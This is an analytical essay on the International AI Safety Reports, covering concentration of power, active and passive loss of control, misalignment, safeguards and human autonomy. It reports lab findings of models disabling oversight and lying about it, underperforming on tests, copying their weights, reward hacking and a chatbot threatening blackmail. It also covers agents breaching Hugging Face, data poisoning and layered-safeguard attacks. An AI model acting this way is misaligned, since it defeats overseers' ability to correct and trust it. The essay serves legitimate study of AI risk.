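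The report also raises political dependence. Bengio and colleagues expect a few companies to dominate decisions about how general-purpose AI develops and where people use it. They add that companies or governments could misuse a widely used model for manipulation, censorship and control. The Interim Report had put the concern about decision-making more strongly, warning that AI could centralise decisions in a few companies more than ever before. Both versions say only that this raises questions of governance, and neither proposes a way to measure or counter such power.

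Fixing one kind of dependence can leave the others in place. A second supplier would help the hospitals negotiate prices, but would not protect them from an outage at a cloud provider that both suppliers used. Running an open-weight model on their own computers would free the hospitals from price rises and suspensions, but they would still share the model's flaws with everyone else who had downloaded it and would have to fix them themselves. A publicly owned national model would end their reliance on a foreign company, but would tie every hospital in the country to one system.

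Political dependence also differs from a loss of human influence to AI. If the developer gains a say in how the hospitals treat patients, influence passes from doctors and local officials to other people. A society could become very unequal this way while people remained in charge of every system. The two processes may still reinforce each other, since people who already have little say will find it hard to object when AI takes over more of the work.

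### What remained in 2026

The footnote on the 2026 report's narrower scope doesn't mention market concentration or the research divide, but it introduces its examples with "such as", so the list isn't meant to be complete. Bengio's general reason for the narrower scope presumably applies to both subjects, although his foreword and the statement of scope don't give a specific reason for leaving out either one.

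Bengio and colleagues focus on the frontier because scientific understanding is thinnest there, but that reason only partly fits these subjects. Market concentration results largely from the cost of reaching the frontier. Single points of failure were also poorly understood, and according to the January 2025 report, nobody had a way to model them. The research divide is easier to leave out, because much of it stems from older inequalities in internet access and education, and the 2025 report found AI's own contribution hard to isolate. This may have been the reasoning, but it is a guess.

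The chapter on capabilities still contains much of the factual material about cost, with newer figures. Bengio and colleagues report that leading training runs cost about $500 million in computing power alone, and that the next generation may cost $1 billion to $10 billion. They cite one study's estimate that a single AI company holds 10 to 40 per cent of the world's data-centre AI chips at any one time. Meta has announced plans to spend $65 billion on computing infrastructure, and OpenAI $500 billion. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, up from 200 million a year before.

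Bengio and colleagues use most of these numbers to assess how fast AI will improve. For example, they use the estimate of chip ownership to argue that shortages will probably not hold back the largest models before 2030, because big companies can secure a large part of the supply. The same estimate might mean that hospitals and universities will struggle to get chips of their own. The figures are indirect evidence of concentration because they show what developers spend and own and how many people use one product, but not how the whole market is divided.

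Other findings in the 2026 report suggest that dependence on the largest firms is weakening in some respects. In distillation, developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly fine-tuned a model this way for about $10,000, although that sum excludes the initial training. Distillation and methods that spread training over many machines or sites have made many projects less reliant on large, centralised computing facilities, so developers with fewer resources can increasingly build powerful systems.

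Developing the most capable models has therefore become more expensive, while catching up with them has become cheaper, as the gap between Gemini Ultra and Llama 2 already shows. For the hospitals, this could mean more suppliers to choose from and a better chance of leaving one. It does less to reduce political dependence because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, distillation needs an existing model to imitate and cannot advance the frontier. Followers therefore still rely on a few leaders to determine what the most capable systems can do.

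The remaining discussion of poorer countries' unequal position is mostly about AI performance and adoption. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models correctly answered 79 per cent of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12 per cent of those about Ethiopia. They list this gap among the limitations of current systems, next to difficulty counting objects in pictures. They mention export controls on advanced chips, an obvious way for one state to put pressure on another, as something that could slow the development and use of AI.

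In one of the report's forewords, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw writes that it reviews wider impacts on "labour markets, human autonomy and concentration of power". Concentration of power, unlike the other two, has no section of its own, so he may have been working from an earlier plan or summarising loosely. The labour section still has a sentence about income shifting to the owners of capital. The summary of the risk management chapter mentions developers' incentives to keep important information to themselves, and recommends stronger critical infrastructure to help society absorb shocks. Such infrastructure could limit the damage from a shared failure, whatever its cause.

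The most direct discussion is in a box on attacks against AI systems. Tampering means interfering with a model's development so that it later behaves in ways its users don't expect, for instance by giving it a hidden objective. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers worry an individual or small group could use tampering to gain significant, covert influence over highly capable models. In experiments, developers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives. It is unknown whether anyone could do this in practice with a more sophisticated objective, and other researchers expect ordinary security measures to prevent it.

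The box is in the section on cyberattacks, which the 2026 report classes as malicious use. The 2024 and 2025 reports treated a few people's power over AI as a systemic risk, even when companies had gained that power simply by succeeding. The box covers only power gained by secretly interfering with a model. The 2026 chapter on risks has no obvious section for the influence a company gains over hospitals, banks and ministries because they all buy its product.

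## Loss of control when AI systems undermine oversight

Loss of control means that nobody controls an AI system. It does not include a company gaining influence over hospitals and banks through its AI, because the company still controls that AI. All the reports treat loss of control as a possible future event, but the definition and the range of events it would cover have changed with each long edition.

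### The definition in each edition

In May 2024, Bengio and colleagues defined loss of control as a future in which society "can no longer meaningfully constrain" some advanced AI agents, even after it becomes clear that the agents are causing harm. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 instead described AI systems that come to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 report also describes systems operating outside anyone's control, but says that regaining control must be "extremely costly or impossible".

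The 2025 definition depends on whether people know how to regain control, while the 2026 definition depends on how costly that would be. Suppose an AI system has copied itself onto thousands of rented servers, and removing it would require switching off several large cloud providers for a week. The path to regaining control is clear, so on a strict reading the case falls outside the 2025 definition, but it is costly enough to meet the 2026 one. If engineers instead had no idea how to stop a system one evening but found a cheap fix the next morning, only the 2025 definition would cover that night. The 2026 section does not explain the change, which may have been meant only as a clarification.

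The 2025 report also defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt its behaviour if it acts in unwanted ways. Together with the word "anyone", this definition limits loss of control to cases where no person or organisation can adjust or halt one or more particular AI systems. A stolen model doesn't qualify, because the thief can still switch it off. Nor does a system that follows its developer's instructions but disregards the government's. A country full of AI systems that all do what their owners want doesn't qualify either, even if most of its citizens have little say left.

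Both full reports distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, from passive loss of control, in which people stop overseeing systems they rely on. They concentrate on the active kind, which has received most of the attention from researchers. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised this concern in the early decades of computing.

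Losing control of an AI system would not necessarily be catastrophic. In May 2024, Bengio and colleagues pointed out that computer viruses have long spread in large numbers, almost irreversibly, without bringing down the internet. At the other extreme, some experts take seriously the possibility that humanity would be marginalised or die out. The January 2025 report noted that researchers had described the route from loss of control to catastrophe only in broad terms. The 2026 section covers only particularly severe scenarios, so it would probably exclude something like a persistent but harmless virus.

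### Two conditions and then three

In January 2025, Bengio and colleagues argued that the likelihood of active loss of control depends mainly on whether AI systems will develop capabilities that allow them to undermine human control, and whether they would use those capabilities to do so. They treated the deployment environment only as a qualification to the first question, since a system with few connections and strong safeguards would need greater capabilities to escape. The 2026 report makes the deployment environment a third condition.

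The 2026 report lists seven capabilities relevant to loss of control. An AI system might need to act autonomously over many steps, deceive people, infer what they believe, persuade them, evade oversight, and make or maintain copies of itself. The seventh capability is situational awareness, which means using information about itself or its circumstances, such as signs that researchers are testing it. Bengio and colleagues define all seven by observable outputs, so "deception" doesn't imply that a system is conscious. The 2025 list had ten entries. The three without a counterpart in the 2026 list are developing AI, offensive cyber capabilities and general research, although the 2026 section mentions the first two elsewhere. Experts don't know which combination of capabilities would be enough for loss of control.

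Three features of the deployment environment matter most. Criticality is the importance of what the AI system works with, such as a power grid or a financial system. Access is the channels through which it can affect the world, and permissions are the actions it is allowed to take. An AI system that helps run a power grid works in a critical environment whatever its design, but the operator can still decide whether to connect it to the internet, and whether it may open and close switches or only recommend this to an engineer. A customer service chatbot usually has low criticality, little access and few permissions. A system with access to cloud computing could rent more computers or copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) elsewhere.

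A government could act on the third condition directly, because people decide what access and permissions a model has. By contrast, researchers have to discover what a model can do and how it tends to behave, and they may get it wrong. A ministry can refuse to let a model make payments even if it doesn't know whether the model is trustworthy. Such limits take time and money and give up some of the benefits of AI, and Bengio and colleagues expect competition to push companies towards fewer of them.

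Because all the conditions must hold together, moderate disagreements about each can multiply into a very large disagreement about the risk. Someone might see a one in two chance that AI systems will become capable enough within some period, the same chance that such a system would act against human control, and the same chance that people would then give it the opportunity. Their overall estimate would be one in eight, while someone who puts each chance at one in ten would arrive at one in a thousand. These numbers are illustrative, because the reports' sections on loss of control don't estimate the probability of any condition.

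### Misalignment

An AI system might undermine human control because somebody wants it to. In January 2025, Bengio and colleagues quoted a founding figure of modern machine learning who believes that "we should not resist succession" by AI. Other people might want to cause harm, or to protect a system from interference. One person with a sufficiently capable system might be able to undermine human control by instructing it to resist interference and ignore all later requests. The 2026 report adds that some users who grow attached to AI systems may want to free them from restrictions on ethical grounds. Nobody knows how common such motives are, and as of January 2025 there had been little work on safeguards against them. This deliberate case doesn't fit well in the category of malfunctions, which are supposed to be unintended.

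The more common concern is misalignment, an AI system's tendency to act against the intentions of its developers, users or society. Mild forms already occur. An early version of one leading chatbot threatened to blackmail, hack and expose a philosophy professor who was using it, although nobody had intended it to. Neither full report takes a position on whether such episodes foreshadow worse ones.

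One cause of misalignment is goal misspecification, in which training rewards something other than what the developers want. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which people with limited time gave feedback on an AI system's summaries of texts. As training went on, the summaries became more convincing but less accurate, and often included fake quotations that the raters believed were real. The raters meant to reward accuracy, but because they were short of time, they rewarded summaries for seeming accurate.

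Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the reward is correct. Both full reports describe an AI system that researchers rewarded for picking up a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always in the same place. When the researchers moved it, the system ignored the coin and went to the old location. Picking up the coin and going to that location had earned the same reward throughout training, so the rewards did not distinguish between the two goals. The system in this experiment could do little besides play the game, and in January 2025 there was little evidence that misgeneralisation was a major cause of misalignment in general-purpose AI.

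It is unclear whether either problem gets worse as AI improves. Harder tasks are more difficult for people to judge, and more capable systems find more ways to earn rewards without doing what was intended. But human feedback has made models much less likely to produce offensive text, and AI tools can help raters spot mistakes. Misgeneralisation usually declines when a system sees a wider range of examples. However, a capable system could learn a wrong lesson that a simpler one could not. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a dog that is told off for jumping on the sofa and learns to stay off it only when its owner is at home. They call the AI equivalent deceptive alignment. The system behaves well at first, or while people are watching, which makes the misalignment hard to detect.

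To explain why a system with a wrong goal would resist control, the 2024 and 2025 reports use mathematical models of goal-directed AI. Most goals are harder to achieve under an overseer who might interfere, so a system that plans well enough tends to do better by evading the overseer. Even a system whose only goal was to fetch coffee would have a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since it could not fetch coffee afterwards.

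The argument has several weaknesses. Some of the models assume that a system is equally likely to draw any possible lesson from its training, or that its goal is chosen at random, while real developers have considerable influence over what their systems learn. The models also rely on "goals", which nobody can observe directly in a general-purpose AI model. In May 2024, Bengio and colleagues added that, according to philosophical research, a random goal does not imply all of the behaviours in question. Given these objections, the argument is a reason to look for behaviour that undermines control, but a poor basis for estimating how likely that behaviour is. The 2026 section relies on experiments instead.

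### The evidence and the verdicts

In May 2024, Bengio and colleagues reported broad agreement that existing AI systems posed no significant risk of loss of control because their capabilities were too limited. Agents hardly worked at the time. Apart from the mathematical models, the evidence was mostly early experiments and a few cases in which AI systems had learned, without instruction, to create false beliefs in others because this helped them achieve a goal.

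The January 2025 report reached the same conclusion with slightly more evidence. OpenAI had performed or commissioned tests of its o1 models for all ten capabilities on the list. An outside research organisation found that o1 was much better than earlier models at inferring what others believe and had the basic capabilities for simple "scheming", or achieving goals by evading human oversight. Bengio and colleagues called the overall progress modest and wrote that experts agreed current capabilities were too weak to create any meaningful risk of active loss of control.

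The First Key Update (Bengio et al., October 2025) describes a small number of studies in which models recognised that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour. Some produced outputs that misled evaluators about their capabilities or training objectives, for instance by underperforming. Developers rely on evaluations to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, but if a model behaves differently during a test, the result is a poor guide to how it will behave once released. The update also cites research that found these abilities too unsophisticated to cause harm in deployment. Evaluators might learn more from the reasoning steps that newer models write out before they answer, but those steps don't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

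The 2026 report has more results of this kind, still mostly from laboratories. Models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and made false statements about doing so when confronted. Some scored lower than usual on capability tests when they had information that a high score would lead to restrictions. In at least one study, a model copied to new servers what the researchers had presented as its own weights. Leading models also began to show situational awareness reliably in tests by their developers and experiments by outsiders. Evaluators increasingly have to deal with reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut that scores well without doing the intended task.

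Experiments like these show that a behaviour is possible under conditions researchers have arranged, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it would occur in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues write that AI systems did not consistently show the relevant capabilities in deployment, and that even in the laboratory they usually failed in basic ways or were detected. For example, models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. Loss of control would also require a system to combine several capabilities over long periods in the real world. The report concludes that current AI shows early signs of these capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control.

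All three long reports therefore conclude that the AI systems of their time could not cause a loss of control, but the reasons have become narrower. In 2024, AI systems lacked nearly all the capabilities they would have needed. The 2026 report finds rudimentary versions of many of these capabilities and bases its conclusion on poor reliability, short periods of autonomous work and the inability to combine skills. Developers are trying to overcome all three limitations for commercial reasons.

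Experts disagree much more about future systems than about current ones. The 2024 and 2025 reports described three groups: those who find loss of control implausible, those who find it likely, and those who think it is not very likely but severe enough to deserve attention. The third group's estimate went from "low-likelihood" in 2024 to "modest-likelihood" in 2025. The 2026 summary mentions only people who find it implausible and people who find it likely enough to merit attention. Many sceptics argue that AI will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

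The reports also differ in how they use a statement in which several hundred AI researchers and developers called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues noted that the statement did not explicitly mention loss of control. The 2025 report counts loss of control among the concerns that led people to sign it. That may well be true, but signing a statement about extinction is weak evidence of what someone thinks about extinction through loss of control.

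### Longer tasks and the Hugging Face breach

Of the judgements about loss of control in the International AI Safety Report 2026, the one about autonomy has probably dated fastest. The report said that agents could not yet operate on their own for as long as loss of control would require. It measured this with the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that an AI system completes half the time. This horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

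The recent pace was faster than the seven-month average. According to the First Key Update, the leading time horizon rose from 18 minutes to more than two hours within about a year, a doubling at least every four and a half months. If that pace continued for another year, two hours would become about 13, compared with between six and seven at the average pace. Time horizons are measured on software and reasoning tasks under test conditions, and a success rate of one in two is far too low for a long plan in which every step has to work. But they show how quickly one of the report's reasons for reassurance can weaken.

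In 2026, agents also acted outside the limits of the evaluation at OpenAI when they breached Hugging Face. All three of the 2026 report's conditions were present to some degree. The agents could break into a real company's systems, they did so, and the environment must have allowed them to reach the outside world.

Even so, the breach alone does not meet the report's definition of loss of control, which requires that agents come to operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. People can still be able to shut down the agents responsible for a serious, unauthorised break-in. The title of the UN panel's brief on the breach refers to risk factors for loss of control coming together, not to an actual loss of control.

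The panel's own definition sets a lower bar, because it depends partly on whether people can still reliably keep an AI system within limits. An evaluation whose agents end up in another company's systems is a direct reason to doubt that they can. The Safety Report has no obvious place for an event this serious but still recoverable. Its section on loss of control refers readers to the section on reliability for current cases of unintended behaviour, so the breach would be grouped with cases such as chatbots making up facts.

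### Safeguards in the Second Key Update

The Second Key Update, by Bengio and colleagues, reviews technical safeguards at three stages. These safeguards are meant to prevent misuse and to prevent or limit malfunctions.

| Stage | Examples | Main risks | A known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Removing dangerous material from the training data; human feedback; training models to resist attacks | Misuse, unreliable answers | Skilled attackers succeed about half the time within ten attempts |
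| Deployment | Monitoring requests, internal computations, written reasoning and outputs; asking users to confirm an agent's plan | Misuse, malfunctions | Feedback based on written reasoning can lead a model to conceal it |
| After deployment | Watermarks; ways to identify models and individual agents | Misuse, unclear responsibility for harm | Fairly simple editing can remove or forge watermarks |

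Much of the measured evidence on safeguards is about misuse. One study collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on AI models from members of the public, and another found that 250 malicious documents in the training data could be enough to make a model misbehave in response to particular prompts. These results show how well safeguards withstand outsiders. In an active loss of control, the AI system itself would work against the safeguards, possibly with information about how they operate, so safeguards that stop outsiders may not stop it.

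The safeguards most relevant to loss of control are those used during deployment. Developers can monitor an agent's reasoning and actions, keep it in a sandbox (an environment that prevents it from acting directly on the outside world), and require a person to approve its plans. The update warns that oversight gets harder as agents act faster and in more complex environments. It also reports that models that researchers had trained to write insecure code later gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects, a form of misalignment that no filter on requests would address.

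Each safeguard has gaps, so developers combine several, an approach called defence-in-depth. This helps less if the safeguards tend to fail together, as with the hospitals that share one AI system. If a model could tell when it was being observed, that ability might get it past several monitors. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which attacks designed to break each layer in turn defeated multi-layered safeguards.

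Companies' safety frameworks are supposed to determine when stronger safeguards are necessary. They focus mainly on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber capabilities and autonomous behaviour, so they at least partly cover loss of control. But developers have no clear method for deciding how much risk is acceptable or which capabilities should trigger which response, and many of the measures are voluntary. The 2026 report describes methods aimed more directly at misaligned systems, such as using some AI systems to oversee others, and "AI control", a field it calls nascent that develops ways to manage systems that may be misaligned.

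Nearly all of these safeguards act on a model, its outputs or its users. They can stop an agent from copying its weights or a criminal from getting help with a weapon. But a monitor has nothing to flag when a firm replaces its translators with an AI tool that works as intended, or when every hospital in a region buys the same tool. The update mentions societal resilience as a further layer of defence but defers discussion of it to the 2026 report.

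## Passive loss of control through delegation

People can also lose control of an AI system that does nothing to resist them. In January 2025, Bengio and colleagues called this passive loss of control. It begins when people delegate important decisions to AI. The decisions may be too opaque, complex or fast to "allow for or incentivise meaningful oversight", or people may trust them so strongly that they stop checking them unless required to. Competition can push companies and governments to delegate more than they otherwise would.

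Bengio and colleagues cite two works for this idea. Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2020) is about the problem of controlling AI. *TASRA* (2023), by Russell and Andrew Critch, classifies risks that AI poses to whole societies. Russell has advised on all three long reports.

### Why oversight lapses

A decision is opaque if nobody can find out how the AI system reached it. Bengio and colleagues (2026) write that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, because models spread information across billions or trillions of parameters. Techniques for explaining models rely on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly. Even a fully documented decision may be too complex to review because it depends on more facts than a reviewer can weigh. Speed can also prevent review, as when a bank's software blocks a payment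 within milliseconds, before anyone could look at the decision.

Oversight can also be possible but not worth the cost, which is presumably why the definition includes the word "incentivise". Suppose checking a decision costs £30 in staff time, and one decision in 100 is wrong. Finding one error then costs £3,000 on average. If the system improves until only one decision in 1,000 is wrong, finding an error costs £30,000. Checking gets harder to justify as the AI gets better, and a manager who cuts the checks may seem to be managing the budget well. But the calculation ignores that checking would also reveal if the error rate went up again.

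The evidence on trust comes from research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs. In January 2025, Bengio and colleagues cited two reviews: *Automation Bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012), from a medical informatics journal, and *We and It* (Chugunova and Sele, 2022), which covers experiments on how people interact with machines. They concluded that people often follow automated recommendations complacently. But a person who receives a recommendation still makes the decision, so these findings apply less directly to systems that decide alone. People who use a very accurate system may also be right to follow nearly all its advice, though they may still lose the habit of looking for exceptions.

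Competition affects how much people delegate in the first place. If one insurer uses AI to settle claims within a minute, rivals whose staff read every claim may lose customers, even if all the insurers would prefer to keep the staff. Bengio and colleagues cited no source when they introduced this mechanism, but they argued later in the section that competition can lead companies and countries to accept larger risks. Competition is also the hardest of these causes for one organisation to deal with. An insurer can retrain staff who have grown complacent, but it may need a rule that binds the whole industry to relieve the pressure from rivals.

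### A benefits agency

A hypothetical benefits agency decides 2,000 applications for housing support a day. Its 40 caseworkers each decide 50, with a little under ten minutes per application. The agency buys an AI system that recommends a decision, and the caseworkers agree with 98% of its recommendations. Management concludes that each caseworker could handle 200 applications a day and keeps ten of them, who now have less than two and a half minutes per application.

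A year later, the agency lets the system decide on its own. A few caseworkers stay on to handle appeals and review a random sample of 20 decisions a day. They rarely find an error, so the agency eventually ends the reviews and lets the system handle appeals as well. Once the last experienced caseworkers retire, nobody left at the agency has ever decided an application without AI.

Control, as the January 2025 report uses the term, includes the ability to oversee a system as well as to switch it off. The agency could still oversee the system after the move to automatic decisions, because the caseworkers who reviewed the sample could notice a bad pattern and have it corrected. It loses control when it has dropped the sample and no longer employs anyone who could judge an application, even though the system applies the rules as accurately as it did on the day the agency bought it. From then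 on, the agency has no independent way to tell whether the decisions are right. It can still switch the system off at any time, but 2,000 people a day would then wait for a decision that nobody could make.

Control was arguably lost earlier, when caseworkers had two and a half minutes per application and approved almost everything. The 2026 glossary describes keeping a "human in the loop" as having people review and approve an AI system's actions before it carries them out. The caseworkers formally did this, but whether they did it in practice depends on how many wrong recommendations they would have caught. The agency could have tested this by inserting some on purpose. A law that requires human approval could therefore still allow passive loss of control.

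It isn't obvious that anyone at this agency has been harmed, and applicants may be getting better decisions than before. In May 2024, Bengio and colleagues wrote that a lack of control is not harmful in itself but makes various harms much more likely. Problems might start if a new government changes the rules for housing support and nobody at the agency can check whether the system applies the new rules.

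### How the 2025 report sorts the scenarios

A diagram in the January 2025 report sorts loss of control scenarios by whether AI systems actively undermine human control and, if they do, whether someone designed or instructed them to. The table applies these distinctions to the benefits agency.

| Kind of loss of control | Does the AI system undermine control? | Did somebody intend it to? | Example at the agency |
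|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | No | Not considered | Staff stop checking decisions and lose the skill to do so |
| Active and intentional | Yes | Yes | An employee instructs the system to resist changes and ignore later requests |
| Active and unintentional | Yes | No | After training that rewarded few complaints, the system hides wrong decisions from reviewers |

According to the caption, researchers have paid most attention to scenarios that are active and unintentional.

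The diagram includes intent only for active scenarios, although people can also cause passive loss of control on purpose. A government might delegate unpopular decisions to AI so that no official has to answer for them. Someone would then have wanted the loss of control, even though the AI system did nothing to undermine human control. Training staff to be more alert would help little in that case.

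In the caption, Bengio and colleagues also note that the terminology is not standardised. They mention a related distinction between sudden "decisive" and gradual "accumulative" scenarios, from Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Her distinction is about pace, so it doesn't exactly match the one between active and passive loss of control. The agency lost control passively and gradually. But a government that handed its air defences to AI during a crisis might passively lose meaningful oversight within days, and a system that actively undermined control might do so gradually.

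### From risk factor to footnote

The Interim Report, published by Bengio and colleagues in May 2024, does not use the terms "active" and "passive", but it already contains much of the idea of passive loss of control. It lists pressure to delegate decisions to AI among the possible causes of loss of control. It says that over-reliance on AI agents would make oversight harder, and that economic pressures might favour automation despite its negative consequences. For the latter point it cites a work also used in its labour-market section, which suggests that Bengio and colleagues saw a connection between the two subjects. The report also warns that automating decisions in government, the military or the courts might raise concerns about AI's influence on important societal decisions.

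In 2024, Bengio and colleagues treated delegation as a risk factor that made loss of control more likely. In January 2025, they made it the basis for a distinct kind, passive loss of control. They gave this kind only one paragraph before turning to active loss of control, on the grounds that most discussions focus on the active kind. That reason reflects what researchers talk about and does not imply that passive loss of control is less likely or less serious.

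Bengio and colleagues wrote little more about passive loss of control. They said that researchers had described the route to catastrophe only in broad terms, for both active and passive loss of control, and cited works including Kasirzadeh's, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023). In their list of evidence gaps, they wrote that passive scenarios had received "particularly limited study".

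Bengio and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that experts agreed current AI was too weak to create a meaningful risk, but they were referring to active loss of control. Passive loss of control only requires a system good enough for people to let it make decisions. The system doesn't have to deceive anyone, evade monitoring or copy itself. Of the three conditions in the 2026 report (capabilities, a harmful propensity and an enabling environment), the passive kind depends mostly on the last, because people choose what to delegate. Some employers already let much simpler software influence whom they dismiss, so existing AI may well be capable enough for some passive scenarios. Neither full report's section on loss of control assesses how likely these scenarios are.

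The International AI Safety Report 2026 defines passive loss of control only in a footnote and a matching glossary entry. It attributes this kind to the "broad adoption" of AI and to over-reliance on it for decisions and "other important societal functions". This definition is broader than the 2025 one in that it covers more than decisions. However, loss of control at a single benefits agency would count under the 2025 definition and probably not under this one, which requires broad adoption. The new definition also covers a narrower set of causes. "Over-reliance" describes complacent caseworkers well, but it fits poorly for an insurer that knows the risks of delegation and goes ahead because its rivals have.

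The footnote cites only the January 2025 report, so it leads readers back to the same paragraph and the works by Russell and Critch. The list of evidence gaps for loss of control also no longer includes the warning about limited study. Keeping the warning would have been more useful, because nothing in the 2026 section suggests that anyone has filled the gap.

According to the footnote, the report "partly" discusses similar scenarios in its section on human autonomy, and this is accurate. The section covers automation bias, but it is mostly about individuals who use AI and contains little about organisations that delegate decisions. The passage closest to the benefits agency case is a remark that weaker decision-making skills could impair people's ability to oversee AI in critical sectors. Bengio and colleagues call this possibility highly speculative.

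The 2026 report discusses the other mechanisms elsewhere. Competition comes up in the section on loss of control, where Bengio and colleagues write that deployers may expect a lasting advantage from adopting AI early. The chapter on risk management covers the difficulty of explaining a model's outputs. A policymaker could read all these passages without realising that they describe parts of the same problem.

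### Whether it is a malfunction

All the reports put loss of control under malfunctions. The 2026 glossary defines a malfunction as a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended, resulting in incorrect or harmful outputs or disruption. The benefits agency's system operates as intended and its outputs are correct, so the agency can lose control without a malfunction in this sense.

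The glossary describes an AI system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat interface, so the term probably doesn't cover the agency's caseworkers. If the agency and its staff did count as part of the system, the classification might fit, because the agency meant to monitor the decisions and failed to, which means the system as a whole did not work as intended.

A better argument is that passive loss of control lets malfunctions go unnoticed. Suppose the government raises the income limit for housing support, and a faulty update applies the new limit to only half the applicants. An agency with no reviewers might take months to discover this malfunction, and the delay would make it much more harmful. But the agency had already lost control before the update, so the malfunction did not cause the loss of control.

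Keeping the two kinds together is also practical, because in both people can no longer correct what an AI system does, and readers can find that outcome covered in one place. But a section on malfunctions naturally concentrates on what AI systems do wrong, so its evidence and safeguards are of little use to an agency whose problem is that its staff have stopped checking the system's work.

The passive kind does not fit the definition of loss of control very well. The January 2025 wording excludes cases with a clear path to regaining control. The agency has such a path, since it could hire and train new caseworkers and start reviewing samples again, though this might take years and cost a great deal. The 2026 section's test depends on how costly it is to regain control, which fits the agency's case better, but that section leaves out the passive kind. The 2026 glossary still has the older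 wording.

Systemic risk is a closer match. The 2026 glossary defines systemic risks as those that arise from how AI development and deployment change "human behaviour, organisational practices, or societal structures", and not directly from AI capabilities. Caseworkers who no longer check decisions have changed their behaviour, and an agency that drops its sample has changed its practices. By these definitions, passive loss of control belongs with the systemic risks, and the footnote also refers readers there. Scale is still a difficulty. The glossary sets no minimum, but in January 2025 Bengio and colleagues described systemic risks as "broader societal risks", and a single agency that lost control of its decisions would hardly be one, nor would it count as a malfunction.

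## The 2026 category of risks to human autonomy

The 2026 report has a new section on human autonomy, which is cross-referenced in its footnote on passive loss of control. Autonomy is the capacity to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them. The concept comes largely from moral philosophy and psychology, where it mostly describes individual people.

### Authenticity, agency and competence

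Bengio and colleagues divide autonomy into authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that a person's values and motives are her own and don't result from manipulation or deception. Agency means that she has the opportunity, ability and freedom to carry out her choices. Both depend on competence, which covers understanding, planning and self-regulation.

Suppose a nurse has wanted for years to retrain as a teacher. She talks to a chatbot whose developer earns more the longer she stays online, and over some months its replies convince her that she would hate teaching. Her competence and agency are intact, because she could still compare courses, apply and pay the fees, but her wish to stay in nursing is no longer quite her own. If a college's automated admissions filter instead rejected her application without anyone reading it, she would lose agency but still know what she wanted and why.

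Competence is harder to damage on its own. If the nurse had let an AI system plan everything for so long that she could no longer compare two courses herself, she would probably also be easier to steer and worse at getting what she wanted.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 presents its evidence on autonomy under three headings: decision-making competence, self-regulation and wellbeing, and information environments. Most of the measured effects concern competence. The report covers deliberate manipulation, the most obvious threat to authenticity, in its section on malicious use. None of the headings is about opportunity or freedom, although the definition of autonomy includes agency, the part closest to having a say in decisions. The report mentions that AI can influence institutions' decisions about people, but it describes no study of people whose applications were rejected this way.

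### Colonoscopy with and without AI

According to the 2026 report, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6 per cent lower after several months of working with it. The figure comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen. From then on, it switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 procedures after the introduction, when the doctors were getting used to the software.

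Doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. The detection rate therefore fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about 21 per cent in relative terms. Readers who take "6 per cent" as the relative fall will underestimate it by more than two thirds. The word "tumours" may instead make the effect seem worse than it was, because many readers will think of cancer. Doctors found cancer in 0.8 per cent of patients before the introduction and 1.2 per cent afterwards, and the number of advanced adenomas per procedure hardly changed.

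All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the fall. The patients in the later period included more men, who have adenomas more often, which should have raised the detection rate, but they were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31 per cent lower.

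Margaret Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, doubts that the adjustment removed every difference between the groups. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), she notes that the paper doesn't report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could strongly affect what they found. She also finds it unclear whether the later patients who went without AI were chosen at random. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation and identifies no other direct evidence of lost skills among clinicians. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also warns in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that factors other than AI might have influenced the result.

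A larger study from Norway came out in June 2026, too late for the Safety Report. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

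| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with less experience | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| Six with more experience | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

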